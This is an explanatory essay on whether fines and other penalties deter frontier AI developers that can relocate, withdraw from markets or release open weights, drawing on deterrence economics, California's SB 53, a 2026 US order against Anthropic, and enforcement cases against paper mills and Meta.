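# Whether penalties deter frontier AI developers that can relocate or release their models openly

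## Penalties, relocation and open-weight release: the basic terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Governments have started to write safety rules for these companies, with fines and other penalties for breaking them. The penalties are based on an old theory of deterrence, which holds that a company compares what it would gain by breaking a rule with the penalty it can expect, and obeys when the expected penalty is larger. The expected penalty is the chance that the state catches and sanctions the company, multiplied by the size of the sanction.

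The theory usually assumes that the company stays where it is and that a court can still stop what it was doing. Neither is certain with frontier AI. A developer can move to another jurisdiction, stop selling in a market, serve customers from a country where the regulator has no power, or publish its model so that anyone can run it. So it is an open question how well penalties work on companies with those options.

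### Who the rules cover, and what they require

Few companies develop frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that the United States has five to ten such firms, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce.

"At or near the highest capability" is too vague for a statute, because a company has to know in advance whether a rule applies to it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, uses a computing-power threshold instead. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the law in an archive of AI laws, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes any later fine-tuning, meaning further training that adapts an existing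 model. Heavier duties apply to a "large" frontier developer, one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Computing power is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They would prefer the law to target companies, for instance by their total yearly spending on AI research or computing. They add that companies may have a reason to keep their models just under any legal threshold, which would let them avoid penalties without relocating.

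California's rules mostly require developers to look for dangers and disclose what they find. A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. For example, the model might help someone make a biological weapon, or carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. When the developer deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments. It must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury,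 the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

None of those duties forbids a developer to release a model. They limit release only indirectly, by requiring a large developer to comply with the framework it wrote. If that framework promises to hold back a dangerous model, releasing the model breaks the law. At the federal level, President Trump signed an executive order in early June 2026 that let the government vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but developers could decline to take part, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked, but did not order, OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

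Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, got a command.

### Deterring a company and stopping it

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. The order came in a letter, which a US official confirmed was from the Commerce Department (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company concluded that it could only comply by turning the models off for everybody. Anthropic announced this the same day and disputed the grounds for the order (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). About two weeks later the government relaxed the controls and Anthropic restored access (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models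 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

*The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (Shavell, 1993) classifies enforcement methods by the type of sanction, who enforces, and when the enforcer acts. Deterrence and prevention differ in timing. Deterrence leaves the choice with the company and punishes it afterwards if it breaks the rule, while prevention takes the choice away. A speeding fine deters drivers, whereas a locked gate keeps them off the road whatever they think of the fine. For an AI developer, a fine for failing to publish a transparency report is deterrence. A state that stops the developer from buying the chips it needs, or cuts the power to its data centre, is using physical prevention.

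The June order falls between deterrence and physical prevention, as do most legal prohibitions on companies. Anthropic switched off the servers itself, without officials entering a data centre, presumably because defiance would have harmed it more. Bove, writing about the truce that followed, listed some of what the company stood to lose from open hostility with the administration: it relied heavily on federal contracts, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A legal ban on a company therefore depends largely on deterrence, and it weakens as the company has less within the government's reach. Physical prevention doesn't depend on what the company has to lose, but a state can only cut the power to buildings on its own territory.

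The order also depended on a technical fact. Anthropic could turn the two models off because nobody else had a copy.

### Weights, closed models and open-weight release

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large collection of numbers called weights, or parameters. The expensive part is training, which adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. After that, the weights can be copied as easily as any other large file, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

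With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights file and runs the model on computers it controls. Customers send requests through an app or their own software and receive only the answers. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. Open-weight release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1. People often call such models "open source", but this is usually wrong because the developer tends to keep the training data and code private and may attach a restrictive licence.

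The difference matters to a regulator because it determines how much control the developer keeps after release. A company that hosts its model can monitor how people use it, limit the number of requests, cut off a customer, repair a safeguard or shut the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses all of these controls over a downloaded copy. Whoever holds the copy can remove the safety training, connect the model to other software and pass it on, all without the developer's knowledge.

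In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2, then deleted it within hours because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output, according to their apology, which Android Authority reproduced. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded the file and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models. The recall therefore failed without anyone having to defy Microsoft. Anthropic, by contrast, could withdraw a model that it described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

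Even developers who favour openness accept this asymmetry. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release. The paper was written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases models openly.

Although an open-weight model cannot be recalled once released, not everyone can use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that sharing sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, though a determined one will find another copy. Tse and colleagues add that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and skill to run and fine-tune that the danger of misuse lies mainly with well-resourced groups. Licence terms are hard to enforce. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025)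 give the example of Meta, whose terms forbade military use but whose models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. That leaves the measures a developer takes before release, which is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses them.

This matters for frontier regulation largely because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks. In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below its leading closed model at the time on one test of practical know-how related to biological weapons.

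### Four ways to avoid a penalty

Take a company in San Francisco that sells a chatbot all over the world.

Relocation means that a developer moves its legal seat, staff, computers or training runs to another jurisdiction. If California raised its fines, for example, a company could relocate by moving its headquarters and engineers to Texas, or by keeping its headquarters in place and doing its next training run in Canada. Relocating may not free the company from California's law, since a law can apply based on where a company sells its product as well as where it is located.

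In a market withdrawal, the company stays where it is but stops offering its product in one market. For example, it might switch its chatbot off for users in France and keep running it everywhere else. This technically complies with a rule about chatbots on sale in France, because the company no longer offers one there. But French users lose the chatbot, even if the regulator only wanted it made safer.

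A developer can also operate from abroad without ever having been inside the jurisdiction. Suppose a developer in Shenzhen has no office, employees or bank account in France but lets French users sign up on its website. A French court may well fine the developer, but the fine would be hard to collect.

Open-weight release works differently because it puts the model beyond the developer's control. If the San Francisco company publishes the weights and a regulator orders it a month later to cut off people using the model for fraud, it cannot comply. The company is still as easy to find as before, and the state can punish it for the release itself. SB 53 counts making a model available for "use, modification, copying" as deploying it, which seems to cover a public download as well as a paid service. But the company escapes regulation that depends on control after release, when a regulator might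 want it to monitor, repair or stop the model. It may also have fewer incidents to report, because California's 15-day deadline runs from the moment the developer discovers an incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will discover fewer of them.

A single company can use more than one of these routes. DeepSeek, for example, is both a foreign developer and an open-weight one from the perspective of Europe or America. Companies also relocate or release models openly for reasons other than avoiding penalties. They move for cheaper electricity or lower taxes. Open weights let hospitals keep patient records on their own machines, let researchers examine a model directly, and make it easier to adapt a model to a language its developer neglected. A developer might publish its weights for any of those reasons even if there were no penalties, so a release just after a new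 law proves little about why it happened.

### What exactly is the question?

Whether penalties deter frontier developers is too loose a question to test. It is more useful to examine which violations a given sanction reduces, among which developers, and compared with what alternative.

Violations differ in how far a regulator can remedy them afterwards. An incident report is still useful if it arrives three weeks late, but a regulator cannot recall model weights that were wrongly made public. Developers differ in how much they have within reach of the state threatening the penalty. A firm about to list its shares in New York has more within reach of US authorities than the Shenzhen developer above or a start-up with little money. Sanctions also vary, from fines to orders to stop selling, exclusion from government contracts and prison sentences for executives, and a company that would readily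 pay a fine might go to great lengths to avoid one of the others.

People tend to judge a fine without saying what they are comparing it with. A fine might look effective compared with no rule and poor compared with a licence that a developer must obtain before release. The deterred activity may also move to another company or place and continue there, which is called displacement. If one developer abandons a dangerous release for fear of a fine and a rival abroad publishes an equivalent model a month later, the fine has changed the first developer's conduct but perhaps little else.

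Anthropic made an argument of this form against the June order. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find the software flaws that Fable 5 had found in the government's example, so taking Fable away did not remove that ability. Anthropic was not a neutral judge, but comparing a model with what is already available is a recognised method. In the debate over open weights, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose is called marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release in a series can add so little risk that it looks acceptable by itself, while the total risk grows a great deal.

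## How expected penalties deter companies

A developer that skips a required safety test saves money and may reach the market months before its rivals, but it risks a fine. The violation is profitable whenever the company's gain, g, is larger than the expected penalty, pF, where p is the probability of a sanction and F is the fine.

Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) gave the idea that expected penalties deter offences its modern form. He argued that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. He thought economists could therefore explain crime without special theories of the criminal character. His account is easier to believe of companies than of individual offenders, because companies employ people to estimate expected costs.

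### Setting the fine

To work out how large the fine F should be, Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, start with a state that catches every violator. If F equals h, the harm that a violation does to other people, each company pays for the damage it causes, so it breaks the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

If the state catches only some violators, the fine has to make up for the ones who get away. Companies whose gain exceeds pF will violate. Writing z(g) for the number of companies with gain g, the net benefit of all these violations to society is

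∫ (g − h) z(g) dg, taken over every g above pF.

A slightly higher fine F deters companies whose gain from a violation is just above the expected fine pF, where p is the probability of being fined. Deterring them benefits society if their gain is less than h, the harm the violation causes, and makes society worse off if their gain is greater. The best fine is therefore F = h/p, which makes the expected fine equal to the harm.

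Suppose that a violation does $200 million of harm and the state catches one violator in four. The fine should be $200 million divided by 0.25, or $800 million, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. A company that would gain $150 million from the violation then obeys the rule, while one that would gain $250 million breaks it. Under this theory the second company should break the rule, because its gain exceeds the harm.

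That last step has had critics from early on. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, asked what evidence there was that society values the pleasure someone gets from a murder or an arson. He thought the goal should be as much compliance as society is willing to pay for. If a legislature means a safety rule as a prohibition, the fine has to exceed g/p instead of h/p. For a developer that expects to earn $500 million by releasing first, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion at the same odds, even if the harm is still $200 million. The regulator may be able to estimate the harm, but usually only the company knows the gain.

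The probability p depends on winning cases as well as detecting violations. A regulator that notices half of all violations and wins half of the resulting cases has a p of 0.25. Errors reduce deterrence further (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008, *law, public enforcement of*). Suppose that, once investigated, a guilty company escapes the fine with probability a and an innocent one is fined with probability b. A company then violates when its gain exceeds (1 − a − b)pF. With a at 20 per cent and b at 10 per cent, the $200 million expected penalty deters only as much as an error-free one of $140 million. Wrongful fines weaken deterrence because a company that obeys may have to pay anyway. Both errors seem likely under AI safety rules, where experts may disagree about whether a test was adequate.

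A company also responds to how likely it thinks it is to be caught, and under a new law with no enforcement record it can only guess. NYU's *How to Punish a Corporation* cites research in which would-be offenders mostly underestimated their chance of being caught, but warns that this research concerns street crime and may not apply to companies.

The state can make up for some of what it does not know by reducing fines for companies that report their own violations. If a company thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught and fined $800 million, its expected penalty is $200 million. A fine of $199 million for confessing, slightly less than that, gives it a reason to confess and leaves violating almost as unattractive as before. The regulator also hears about the problem early enough to limit the damage. But if the company thinks its chance of being caught is only one in 20, it will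 stay silent unless the fine for confessing is below $40 million.

### Large fines, rarely imposed

Becker concluded that the state should use few inspectors and high fines, because inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing. In the example above, the state could cut the chance of detection from 25 per cent to 5 per cent and raise the fine from $800 million to $4 billion. The expected penalty would still be $200 million, and the state would save most of its inspection budget. By the same reasoning, it could keep cutting inspections and raising the fine until the fine reached the most a violator can pay.

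Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally thought a change in the probability of punishment affected crime more than a change in its severity, and he conceded that none of the leading theories explained why. Polinsky and Shavell add that moderate fines imposed more often may be better for people who dislike risk. For companies, though, the main difficulty is that they often cannot pay as much as the formula requires.

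Suppose the state can reach only $300 million of the company's assets when it imposes the $800 million fine. The expected penalty is then 0.25 times $300 million, or $75 million, so the company, with $150 million to gain, breaks the rule. Raising the fine to $2 billion would not increase the expected penalty. To restore it to $200 million, the state would have to catch two violators in three, which is the opposite of Becker's advice.

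In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that people and companies that could not pay in full for the harm they might cause take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. In Shavell's model, injurers with very little wealth take no care at all. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people.

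He found the problem milder under a negligence rule, where a company escapes liability by meeting a set standard of care. A little more spending on safety can then remove its liability entirely. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any accident regardless of fault, the same spending only makes an accident somewhat less likely. So under negligence, a company may meet the required standard even when its assets would not cover the harm.

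The timing of a penalty also matters, because the state can punish a dangerous act or wait for the harm. Suppose skipping a safety test creates a 1 per cent chance of a $20 billion disaster, so the expected harm is $200 million, as before. If the state penalises only the disaster, a company from which it can collect $300 million expects to lose 1 per cent of that, or $3 million, even if it is certain to be caught afterwards. If the state takes the same $300 million for skipping the test and catches one offender in four, the company expects to lose $75 million. For the rare catastrophes that California's SB 53 concerns, it therefore makes sense to punish the omission, because the state could collect little relative to the harm after a disaster.

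A legal maximum on fines can create the same shortfall for a rich company. If the maximum is $10 million, a company that stands to gain $150 million will break the rule even if it knows the state will catch it, so more inspections won't deter it. A cap set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, but a violation can be worth far more than a few per cent of this year's sales to a young company competing for a market.

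Very high fines for small violations also leave little extra penalty for large ones. Stigler's example was a thief who loses a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well take $5,000. Similarly, if filing a report late carried the maximum fine, a developer that missed the deadline would lose nothing more by also hiding a dangerous result. The incentive to choose the lesser violation, called marginal deterrence, requires larger penalties for larger violations. Polinsky and Shavell point out that to keep this difference, the state may have to set the lower fines so low that they deter nobody. Limited assets make this harder, because a company with $300 million would lose the same amount under any fine above that.

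Stigler also noted that an offender's risk of being caught rises with repetition. If each violation has a 25 per cent chance of being discovered, a company that commits four has a 68 per cent chance of being caught at least once. This gives offenders a reason to commit a few large violations instead of many small ones. Frontier developers make only a few major release decisions a year, so they may be less likely to be caught than a habitual polluter.

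Finally, a fine on a company may hardly affect the people who make its decisions. Suppose a product manager will earn a $5 million bonus if a model ships by December. The shareholders will pay any fine, perhaps years later, when she may be working elsewhere. Shareholders who fear the fine have good reason to supervise her and write a better contract, but they cannot take more from her than she owns. Polinsky and Shavell therefore see a case for threatening individual employees with prison even when the company can pay the fine in full.

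### Putting assets out of reach

A company can change the $300 million figure in the example. Polinsky and Shavell mention firms that move money to related legal entities or offshore accounts and then claim they cannot pay. They propose fining the false claim, using the same formula as before. If the state audits one such claim in five, the fine for lying should be five times the fine for the original offence.

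But much of this shielding involves no lying. In *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2008), the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Kathryn Spier studied business owners who protect assets by borrowing against them. Suppose the company pledges $250 million of its $300 million to a bank as security for a loan and pays the loan out to its shareholders. If a fine later bankrupts the company, the bank takes the pledged assets first and the state gets at most $50 million, so the expected penalty falls from $75 million to $12.5 million. The bank lends on good terms because its claim is safe.

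Che and Spier found that, for a given amount of borrowing, secured lending gives owners a stronger incentive to take care than unsecured debt or outside shareholders would. Because secured credit is cheap, it leaves the owner a larger share of the profits if nothing goes wrong, and so more to lose from an accident. But owners borrow too much this way. Paying victims before any lender would stop the overborrowing but weaken the incentive to take care, so Che and Spier preferred a limit on how much debt can rank ahead of the victims.

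A group can also use subsidiaries to shield its assets from penalties. It might place its riskiest work in a company that owns almost nothing, rents its computers from the parent and uses the parent's technology under licence. Limited liability normally stops creditors from pursuing the parent. Basing the fine on the whole group's revenue makes it larger, but the state can collect it only if the law also makes the parent liable. Much of an AI developer's value also lies in its researchers, who can resign, so a court can't seize that value as it could a building. These problems arise even if the company appears in court.

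### Paper mills and other companies that stayed

Paper mills are hard to move because they need a supply of wood and somewhere to discharge large amounts of wastewater, so they are a useful test of how fines affect companies that stay where they are.

In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills from 1988 to 1996. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could see violations even if no inspector had found them. The mills broke their limits 423 times. Regulators carried out 2,132 inspections, took 44 formal actions short of a fine, such as notices of noncompliance, and imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

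The researchers estimated how likely each mill was to violate its limits in a given month, with and without a recent fine in its state. They controlled for the season, the year, the state and each mill's own history of inspections and sanctions. In the year after a fine, violations across the state fell by about two-thirds. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the mill that was. Their violations were about 64 per cent lower in the first year after the fine and 27 per cent lower in the second. The notices and other milder actions had no detectable effect.

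Shimshack and Ward argue that a $48,000 fine mattered to large mills because they did not know how willing their regulator was to punish anyone, and they took each fine as news about this. In the model's terms, one fine raised the p that every mill in the state perceived. The size of the fine mattered much less. A 1 per cent larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11 per cent. This is roughly what Becker's judges believed, and it counts against relying on very large fines that regulators never impose.

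The estimates warrant caution because they rest on 24 fines from eight authorities and on the mills' own reports, although the mills risked criminal penalties for lying and their figures showed no sign of changing when an inspector was present. More importantly for AI, the mills probably had little to gain from breaking the rules. Only about 2 per cent of them were in violation in an average month, often for ordinary reasons such as poor maintenance. A penalty that persuades a mill to maintain its filters may not persuade a developer to give up a lead over its rivals. Polluting companies were also somewhat mobile. Shimshack and Ward cite earlier research in which US steel mills that could expect heavy enforcement were more likely to close, and another study in which firms placed less of their production in states with stricter rules.

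Research on corporate crime as a whole offers less support for fines. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis that pooled 80 effect sizes from 58 studies, compared laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on offending by companies. Regulatory policy alone did have a significant effect, though not across every type of study. Only the combinations consistently reduced offending among both individuals and companies.

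A non-significant average doesn't show that fines fail, because weak studies can produce the same result. In the team's earlier review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) covered 106 studies and judged the overall quality of the evidence to be low. Older studies were more likely to report that deterrence worked, which may reflect weaker designs. The evaluation organisation 3ie expresses high confidence in this review but low confidence in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues. Braithwaite's *In Search of Donald Campbell* (2016) praises the later review as diligent but identifies limits in the studies behind most of its tests.

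CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention practices, labels corporate deterrence strategies "Ineffective" based on the 2014 review. For punitive sanctions, it relies on ten cross-sectional studies, which compare different companies at the same point in time. Regulators tend to pursue the companies that offend most, so such comparisons can make an effective sanction look useless or even harmful. Similarly, in Shimshack and Ward's study, inspectors visited troublesome mills more often, so inspections appeared to go with more violations until the researchers corrected for this.

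The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The mills filed monthly reports, received about one inspection a year and risked prosecution for false figures. Fines worked there as part of a system that already made violations visible, which is close to what Schell-Busey and colleagues mean by a combination. Fines in an AI law that gives the regulator no way to look inside a company should not be expected to have the same result.

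### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

Large technology companies have paid fines about 100,000 times as large as the average mill's. The effects of those fines are harder to determine because there are so few such companies and regulators usually combine a fine with an order to change something.

Once a company has paid a fine for past conduct, it can't get the money back by changing its behavior, so its next decision depends on the penalty for continuing. A regulator's order makes that penalty more likely, because the regulator is already watching the company and has defined what counts as a breach. A fine that grows every day also makes each day of delay cost the company more.

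In 2012 Facebook accepted an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and privacy regulator. The order carried no fine. Facebook promised to maintain a privacy programme and not to mislead users about their privacy, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia (2020). In March 2018 the FTC opened an investigation after reports that the data firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained tens of millions of users' personal information, according to Tech Policy Press. The FTC alleged that Facebook had repeatedly broken the 2012 order, and in July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

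If the allegations were right, the threat of a penalty did not deter Facebook from breaching its FTC order. Facebook also expected a fine. Willkie's *Facebook settlement with FTC confirmed* (2019) records that the company had set aside $3.0 billion for it in April.

The 2019 settlement also gave Facebook's board more responsibility for protecting user data and required new safeguards, checked by an independent assessor. This changed how the company organised its privacy work, but it is disputed whether it changed how Facebook treated users. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta, formerly Facebook, of continuing to break its promises. According to Insurance Journal (2023), the allegations included giving outside developers access to user data and misleading parents about the controls in Messenger Kids, an app for children. The FTC also said that Meta had not fully complied with the order imposed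 under the settlement. No court has found these allegations proven. The alleged statements about Messenger Kids also predate the settlement, so they are weak evidence of the fine's effect.

Meta's own behaviour is more informative. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion without a trial. But when the FTC proposed to bar it from launching new products without an independent review, and from making money from children's data, Meta went to court. A federal appeals court refused to halt the FTC's case, finding that none of Meta's five constitutional challenges was likely to succeed (Fortune, 2024). Meta continued the dispute, which was still running in June 2025 (Law360, *META PLATFORMS, INC. v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*). Its lawyer argues that only the court that approved the settlement has power over it (Law360, *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*). This suggests that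 Meta minds restrictions on its products more than a large one-off payment, although the 2019 payment also bought an end to the investigation.

Meta's August 2026 settlement with US states again combined a payment with restrictions. The states had accused Meta of designing Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, which it denied. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) puts the payment at about $12.2 billion over ten years. That is about 6 per cent of the roughly $200 billion in possible sanctions that the states had estimated before the trial, according to Voice of America's *Meta погодилась виплатити майже $17 млрд та змінити правила користування*. Polinsky and Shavell's general point about settlements applies here. A defendant settles because it expects to do better than at trial, so settlements dilute deterrence unless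 the state raises the sanctions to compensate. Meta will pay about $459 million more to settle state claims over Cambridge Analytica, eight years after the scandal.

In return, Meta must limit teenagers to two hours a day by default, lock them out overnight and let an auditor check its compliance. *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion* (Smalley, 2026) reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the payment as far less important than these changes. He negotiated both, so he may not be impartial. But a legal commentary, Mondaq's *META Settles Multi-state Child Safety And Privacy Litigation* (2026), gives a specific reason to take the conduct terms seriously, which is that the states can directly enforce a ban on false or misleading statements about safety features, without proving a separate violation of consumer law. That raises p for the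 next offence. It is too early to know how far Meta's conduct will change.

Meta's total payment may rise to $17.1 billion if certain conditions are met, including that other social media platforms accept comparable duties and payments. Meta publicly urged TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same system, arguing that teenagers move between dozens of apps. A company that obeys a burdensome rule alone can lose users to competitors, and Meta seems to have been willing to pay more to avoid that.

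### Repeated fines and daily penalties in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises Meta, whose European headquarters is in Dublin. Between September 2021 and December 2024, the Commission fined Meta's companies roughly 2.8 billion euros in total.

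The number of fines against Meta cannot show whether any of them deterred later violations, because the cases concerned different kinds of conduct, some of which predated the first fine. The two fines of late 2024, for example, dealt with security failures from 2018 and 2019, before the first fine in the series. The count reflects how active the regulator was and how slowly it worked.

Meta's use of personal data for advertising offers a better test, because regulators imposed several kinds of sanction on the same practice in turn. In January 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 390 million euros for targeting advertisements without a valid legal basis and gave it three months to comply. Meta adopted a different legal justification and kept its advertising much the same. In July the EU's highest court undermined the new justification. Ten days later Norway's data protection authority banned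 the practice for three months and threatened to fine Meta one million kroner (about $100,000) for each day it disobeyed. On 1 August Meta announced that it intended to ask European users for consent. The daily fines began two weeks later, and regulators extended the ban across Europe in the autumn. In November Meta let users choose between accepting targeted advertising and paying a monthly subscription.

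The size of Norway's fine cannot explain why Meta changed course, because at $100,000 a day it would have taken more than ten years to match the Irish fine that Meta had just absorbed. But Meta was now running out of legal justifications and faced a ban on a profitable practice. The court ruling, the ban and the daily fine all arrived within six weeks, so nobody can attribute Meta's change to any one of them. Meta also gave up less than the regulators wanted, since most people would presumably accept the advertising rather than pay.

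An order can also fail for reasons unrelated to the company's incentives. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta 1.2 billion euros, the largest GDPR fine up to then, for sending European users' data to the United States. It also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers within five months. Before the deadline, the European Commission approved a new legal framework for such transfers, and the transfers continued.

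The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms, lets the European Commission fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue and then add up to 5 per cent of average daily revenue for each day it fails to comply. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple 500 million euros for restricting how app developers could tell customers about cheaper offers outside its App Store. It fined Meta 200 million euros for making users either consent to personalised ads or pay for a service without ads. Both companies had 60 days to comply or risk daily penalties.

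The fine was about half a day's revenue for Apple. Daily penalties at the maximum rate would have added up to more than that in about 11 days. Apple appealed, but on the last day of the 60-day deadline it announced new terms that let developers promote outside offers more freely and introduced a new set of fees. The timing suggests that Apple was responding more to the deadline than to the fine, which it owed whether or not it changed its terms.

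Meta had already added a free option with less personalised advertising in November 2024, five months before the fine but while the Commission was investigating. The Commission did not accept this as full compliance and warned in June 2025 that daily penalties might follow. In December it announced that Meta would give European users a clearer choice to share less data, starting in January. By then the Commission had not imposed daily penalties on either company. The threat of penalties may have worked, or the Commission may have been reluctant to carry it out while the US government was threatening tariffs over European rules for American technology companies.

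## What changes when a developer can leave or release its model

Meta and Apple stayed in Europe throughout these disputes, and the paper mills did not move. Each company could either comply or keep breaking the rule. A frontier developer may also be able to leave or publish its weights, and the standard model of deterrence includes neither option.

Suppose that a law requires developers to monitor how customers use their models and to cut off anyone doing something dangerous. A developer then has four options, each with its own cost:

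- Complying costs c, which includes the monitoring staff and the customers who switch to a less strict rival.
- Breaking the rule costs the expected penalty, pF.
- Leaving costs L. This is the cheaper of relocation and market withdrawal, and it includes lost sales, moving bills, staff who refuse to go and any penalty that still follows the company.
- Releasing the weights costs R. This is mostly the revenue a developer loses once other people can run its model without paying it, plus any penalty for the release itself, minus savings on hosting and gains in reputation.

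All four are losses compared with breaking the rule and getting away with it, so c is the same amount as the gain g in the standard model. The developer picks the cheapest option. It therefore complies only if

c ≤ min(pF, L, R),

which means that complying costs no more than the smallest of the other three amounts.

In the standard model, a company complies when doing so costs less than pF, so a state can enforce even a very expensive rule by raising the fine, as long as the company can pay. Once a developer can leave or release its model, raising the fine works only until pF reaches the smaller of L and R. Beyond that point, a higher fine brings no further compliance, because developers whose compliance cost is below that level already comply, and those whose cost is above it will leave or release their models instead.

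Developers may have options besides relocating or releasing their models openly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) lists other ways companies respond to heavier duties, such as pushing risk onto downstream users or replacing a regulated practice with a less visible one. Each option adds another number to the right-hand side, which can lower but not raise the limit on what a fine achieves.

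### Two hypothetical developers

The first company, the leader, sells subscriptions to one of the best models in the world. It complies with the rule because that is its cheapest option. Complying would cost $1 billion, while breaking the rule would bring an expected penalty of $1.35 billion (a 45 per cent chance of a $3 billion fine). Leaving would cost $3 billion, and publishing the weights would cost $20 billion because the company would be giving away its main product.

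The follower has a weaker model and few paying customers. Complying would cost it $100 million, and its expected penalty for not complying is $300 million (a 60 per cent chance of a $500 million fine, which it could pay). Leaving would cost more than either. Publishing the weights would cost only $40 million, so the follower releases its model.

The leader complies and the follower does not, even though the follower's expected penalty is three times its compliance cost and the leader's is only 1.35 times its own. A regulator that compared only fines and compliance costs would predict that both comply. The difference in release costs is at least plausible, since developers in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) also generally prefer to stay closed as their models improve.

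The table changes one number at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Developer | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Expected penalty falls to $0.9 billion | Breaks the rule |
| Leader | Expected penalty rises to $10 billion | Still complies |
| Leader | Compliance cost rises to $2 billion | Breaks the rule |
| Leader | Cost of leaving falls to $0.8 billion | Leaves |
| Leader | Cost of release falls to $0.9 billion | Releases |
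| Follower | Expected penalty rises to $3 billion | Still releases |
| Follower | Expected penalty falls to $30 million | Breaks the rule, keeps the model closed |
| Follower | Compliance cost falls to $30 million | Complies |
| Follower | Cost of release rises to $150 million | Complies |

If the leader's compliance cost rises to $2 billion, the state can restore compliance by raising the expected penalty above $2 billion. But if complying costs $4 billion, no fine will work, because the leader can leave for $3 billion. No fine for breaking the monitoring rule will make the follower comply, because it will break the rule if the fine is below $40 million and release its model if the fine is higher.

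Making compliance easier does work on the follower. This agrees with a more general result in *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009), which studies offenders who can put effort into escaping punishment. Making the legal alternative more attractive reduces both offences and avoidance, while harsher punishment may not. A regulator could, for example, supply free testing tools or drop paperwork that does little for safety.

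A developer's loss from an exit can also change without any action by the state. If a rival openly releases a model as good as the leader's, the leader's subscriptions lose much of their value whether or not the leader releases its own model, so it gives up less by releasing it.

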